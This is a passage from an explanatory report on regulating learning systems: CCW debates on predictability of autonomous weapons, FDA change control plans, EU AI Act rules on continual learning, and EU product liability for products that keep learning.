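Russia objected that nobody had explained what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates also saw no agreed definition of these terms. That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, the UK said that the terms had no distinct legal meaning, although engineers and governments use them widely.

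This complaint has some force. Nottingham University, which took part as an observer, later proposed defining predictability as the ability to anticipate reliably a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. The definition does not specify who must anticipate these, with what information or how far ahead. A manufacturer with years of test data and a commander with ten minutes to decide could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same weapon is predictable.

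Türkiye objected to the omission of "adequately". It argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, or for any complex system. Australia, France, Singapore and Japan also wanted a qualifier. They were right that no amount of testing can rule out every surprise. But "adequately" does not set a standard until somebody decides how often and how badly a forecast may be wrong.

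The United States opposed paragraph 32 because it was unclear and duplicated another paragraph, and did not want a new prohibition on something existing law already covers. These objections are hard to reconcile, because a paragraph that only repeats existing law doesn't prohibit anything new.

Pakistan made the fullest case for keeping all four terms: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Predictability and reliability matter for the decision to attack, because people have to judge from the attack's expected effects whether it will be lawful. They can do this only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour and the weapon then behaves that way consistently. Traceability and explainability matter for the investigation afterwards, because investigators can hold somebody responsible only if they can reconstruct what the weapon did and why.

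Utrecht University's delegation thought the group could drop the list of terms and keep most of their substance. It argued that predictability essentially means being able to anticipate a weapon's effects, which paragraph 32 already covered. Traceability was the term least covered elsewhere in the text, and Utrecht suggested adding a sentence telling states to keep records such as operational logs. This seems more practical, since an inspector can check whether a log exists but would struggle to check whether a weapon is "traceable".

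### What survived in September

The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September that kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". Chile and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots regretted the omission that afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript. Peru welcomed the decision to keep the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 33, including the ban on unforeseeable effects. Dropping "explainable" matters more for investigations than for decisions to attack, because a commander can sometimes forecast what a weapon will do without knowing why.

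The chair also removed a paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, some delegations rejected the word "shall" because they considered it treaty language, and the chair feared that replacing it with "should" would weaken existing obligations.

The group adopted its final report by consensus. The official date is Friday 4 September, but the chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (AFP, The Express Tribune, 2026) dates the agreement to Saturday.

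The public debates leave some doubt about what the final report kept. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day that it read the paragraphs containing "must", including 31 and 32, as reflecting only existing obligations. But the numbering had changed overnight, with legal reviews moving from paragraph 38 to 37. Türkiye's paragraph 32 could therefore be either the ban on unforeseeable effects or the rule that used to follow it, which forbids attacks on civilians.

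The chair presented the report to states the following week. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, the chair's summary mentions prohibitions and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, but it doesn't mention predictability by name. The debates therefore show that both provisions were still in the draft the day before adoption, but not that either is in the adopted text. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists that text as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

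In its statement, Türkiye said it joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations. Türkiye also opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

### The November conference

Supporters of a treaty hoped the convention's Review Conference in November 2026 would open formal negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of talks and a draft treaty in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan from Peru's ambassador, with 15 days of talks in each of two years and a draft by 2028. In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls.

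The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. States instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

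Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disagreements. That seems likely if the same states can still block a treaty in 2028. But they have agreed to draft an instrument, which is more specific than the group's previous task of formulating "elements" of one.

Until then, states rely on the existing law of armed conflict. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires many of them to review new weapons before adopting them. Ukraine told the group that some parties to the treaty have no review procedure, while some states outside it have developed effective ones. States are already using weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves.

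If such a weapon does something nobody foresaw, the state remains responsible for its decision to use it. Whether any individual is criminally responsible is harder to establish. Türkiye called this question unsettled for systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. The December text would have states investigate possible violations. It would also have them ensure that these weapons can disable themselves or be switched off in time, though switching a weapon off helps only if somebody notices the problem before it strikes.

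### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The draft rules for weapons restrict learning during a mission. Hospitals may want a device that keeps learning, so the FDA has a procedure for approving its changes in advance.

Normally, an American manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The drug pump that relearns its limits every night might need 365 clearances a year. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which states in advance which changes a device may undergo and how the manufacturer will test each one. If a change follows the plan, the manufacturer can make it without a new submission. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts. For the learning pump, they might look like this (the figures are invented):

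1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer may retrain the limits for one painkiller once a month, for adults on surgical wards, and may set them anywhere from 8 to 14 milligrams an hour.
2. **Modification protocol.** This covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the release of the update. The manufacturer will collect logs from 20 hospitals and test the new limits on cases that it kept out of the training data. It will reject the limits if they allow any dose that a panel of doctors considers dangerous. It will release them to 50 pumps first, and restore the old limits if anything goes wrong.
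3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer compares the risks and benefits of the changed pump with those of the original. For example, new limits might spare patients some pain but also teach the pump the bad habits of tired nurses. The manufacturer then explains how the protocol controls these risks, including any that arise from several changes together.

The FDA therefore has to judge whether the permitted range is tolerable and whether the tests will catch a bad limit within it, but it doesn't have to predict next year's limit.

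| Proposed change to the pump | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Raise the limit from 10 to 12, after passing every test | Record the change and release it |
| Raise the limit from 10 to 12, after failing a test | Keep the old limit |
| Raise the limit to 16 | Treat it as an ordinary change, which would almost certainly need a new clearance |
| Use the pump for newborn babies | Apply for a new clearance, because the patients are different |
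| Make the tests easier to pass | Apply for a new clearance, because this changes the plan itself |
| Let each ward's pumps learn their own limits every night | Apply for a new clearance, because the plan covers only monthly changes by the manufacturer |

The guidance does not rule out the last change in principle, because it covers automatic changes, and changes that differ from one place to another, if the plan describes them. But a manufacturer would need tests that run automatically on every ward, and the FDA would need to trust those tests without seeing the results first.

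The law also limits gradual drift from one product to the next. If a manufacturer seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing a new device with one that has a change control plan, it has to use the version the FDA reviewed, not one that has since changed under the plan.

A plan can go wrong even if the manufacturer follows it exactly. Suppose a dangerous set of limits has a 5% chance of passing the tests. If the manufacturer trains 20 dangerous sets and keeps testing until one passes, there is a 64% chance that one will (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). A good plan therefore caps the number of attempts or requires fresh test cases for each.

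The tests may also target the wrong problem. The phone app that drained the batteries of Tandem's insulin pumps did not change how the pumps calculated doses, so it would have passed a protocol that tested only doses.

Change control plans are already in use. In 2020 the FDA authorised one for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. This shows the agency will accept planned changes to an AI device, but imaging software that a person supervises is a much easier case than a pump that sets its own dose limits. Authorising a plan also doesn't show how patients fared after the changes.

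Some devices that learn do not need a plan for later changes. The FDA cleared the iLet insulin pump as a device that adapts to its user, so each adjustment is part of the product it reviewed. A manufacturer may therefore have two ways to get adaptation approved, either as a feature of the original device or as a series of planned changes to it.

### The EU AI Act: planned changes and feedback loops

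The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices as well as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

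For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. If the pump's documentation covers limits from 8 to 14 milligrams, the pump can learn a limit of 12 without a new assessment, but a limit of 16 would probably require one because the provider had not planned for it and it could make the pump unsafe.

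This gives providers a reason to describe their plans as broadly as possible. A provider that wrote only "the limits will adapt to clinical practice" could claim to have foreseen almost any change. The Act guards against this by requiring a detailed description of the planned changes and of how the system will continue to comply. An outside body would check the description for a pump, but the providers of many other high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, assess their own systems. The FDA reviews every change control plan itself, so an American manufacturer has less freedom to decide what counts as foreseen.

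The Act also deals with feedback loops, which the FDA's three parts cover only indirectly. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must mitigate any loops that remain.

A pump could easily develop such a loop. Suppose that every month it sets its limit 5% above the highest dose that nurses routinely give, and that nurses on a busy ward routinely go up to the limit. Starting from 10 milligrams, the limit would pass 14 in the seventh month and reach about 18 after a year. Each monthly change would be small, and the logs would look as if nurses wanted higher doses. A fixed ceiling of 14 milligrams would stop the rise but not remove its cause. The provider could do that by training the pump on patient outcomes instead of the doses nurses entered.

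Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them in use, correct or withdraw any that do not comply, and report serious incidents. These duties still apply when a system behaves in a way its provider did not foresee, although unforeseen behaviour does not automatically break the law.

There is almost no evidence yet of how well this works. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most systems already on sale by then will come under the rules only if their designs later change significantly. A company could therefore avoid the rules for years by launching early and leaving the design unchanged. This exemption would also discourage it from making safety improvements. The Act excludes systems used only for military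 purposes, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

### Damage: products that continue to learn

A patient injured by the pump can seek compensation under product liability law, which is separate from plan approval and conformity assessment. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products.

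The new directive treats software as a product, whether or not it comes inside a device. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning affects the product.

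According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This rejects the argument that no one should be liable for unforeseeable harm.

Suppose the learning pump raises its own limit to 14 milligrams and a patient dies of an overdose. The manufacturer could try several defences:

| Manufacturer's argument | How it would probably fare |
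|---|---|
| The pump was safe when we sold it | It would fail if the defect came from software still under the manufacturer's control, or from a safety update that it failed to supply |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect | It might succeed, but the manufacturer must show that even the most advanced knowledge available was not enough |
| The regulator approved the pump | It would fail, because approval is not a defence. The manufacturer escapes liability only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect |
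| Somebody else altered the pump | It could succeed if another company substantially modified the pump outside the manufacturer's control. That company could then be liable as a manufacturer |

A manufacturer keeps "control" of a pump after the sale for as long as it can send updates to it, so a pump that is connected to the internet may stay under the manufacturer's control for its whole working life. This also weakens the second defence, because a court would consider what science could have discovered up to the time when control ended, not just up to the day of sale. EU countries may restrict or remove this defence.

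Courts have already had to decide what "discovering" a defect means. In a 2001 English case under the older rules, patients had caught hepatitis C from donated blood. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus but, for part of the period, had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge rejected their defence, holding that it does not cover a known risk, even when the supplier cannot tell which bags are infected. On this reasoning, the maker of a learning pump could not escape liability by showing that nobody could have predicted a particular bad limit, since engineers know that such pumps can learn bad limits. The defence would be more likely to succeed if nobody had ever considered that kind of failure.

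The European Commission's 2018 evaluation of the old directive found that claims failed mainly because victims could not prove the defect or its link to the damage. Under the new directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. If the pump kept no record of its limit on the night of the death, the outcome could depend on these provisions.

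Victims have also been able to rely on the record of a whole group of products. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that every pacemaker or implanted defibrillator in a line with an abnormal risk of failure could count as defective, without proof that a particular patient's device had a fault. This helps victims when pumps all run the same software, but less so when each ward's pumps have learned different limits, because the manufacturer can argue that they no longer belong to one group.

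The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new period. Under the preamble, continuous learning can count as such a modification. However, where product safety law sets a threshold for what is substantial, the directive uses that threshold. If the manufacturer planned the learning under the AI Act, the ten years therefore might not restart, even if the pump behaves very differently in its eleventh year from when the hospital bought it.

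The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If a software agent buys its owner the wrong flights or wrongly refuses somebody a loan, the victim must rely instead on contracts, data protection law or national negligence rules, under which a court may again ask what the company should have foreseen. The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.
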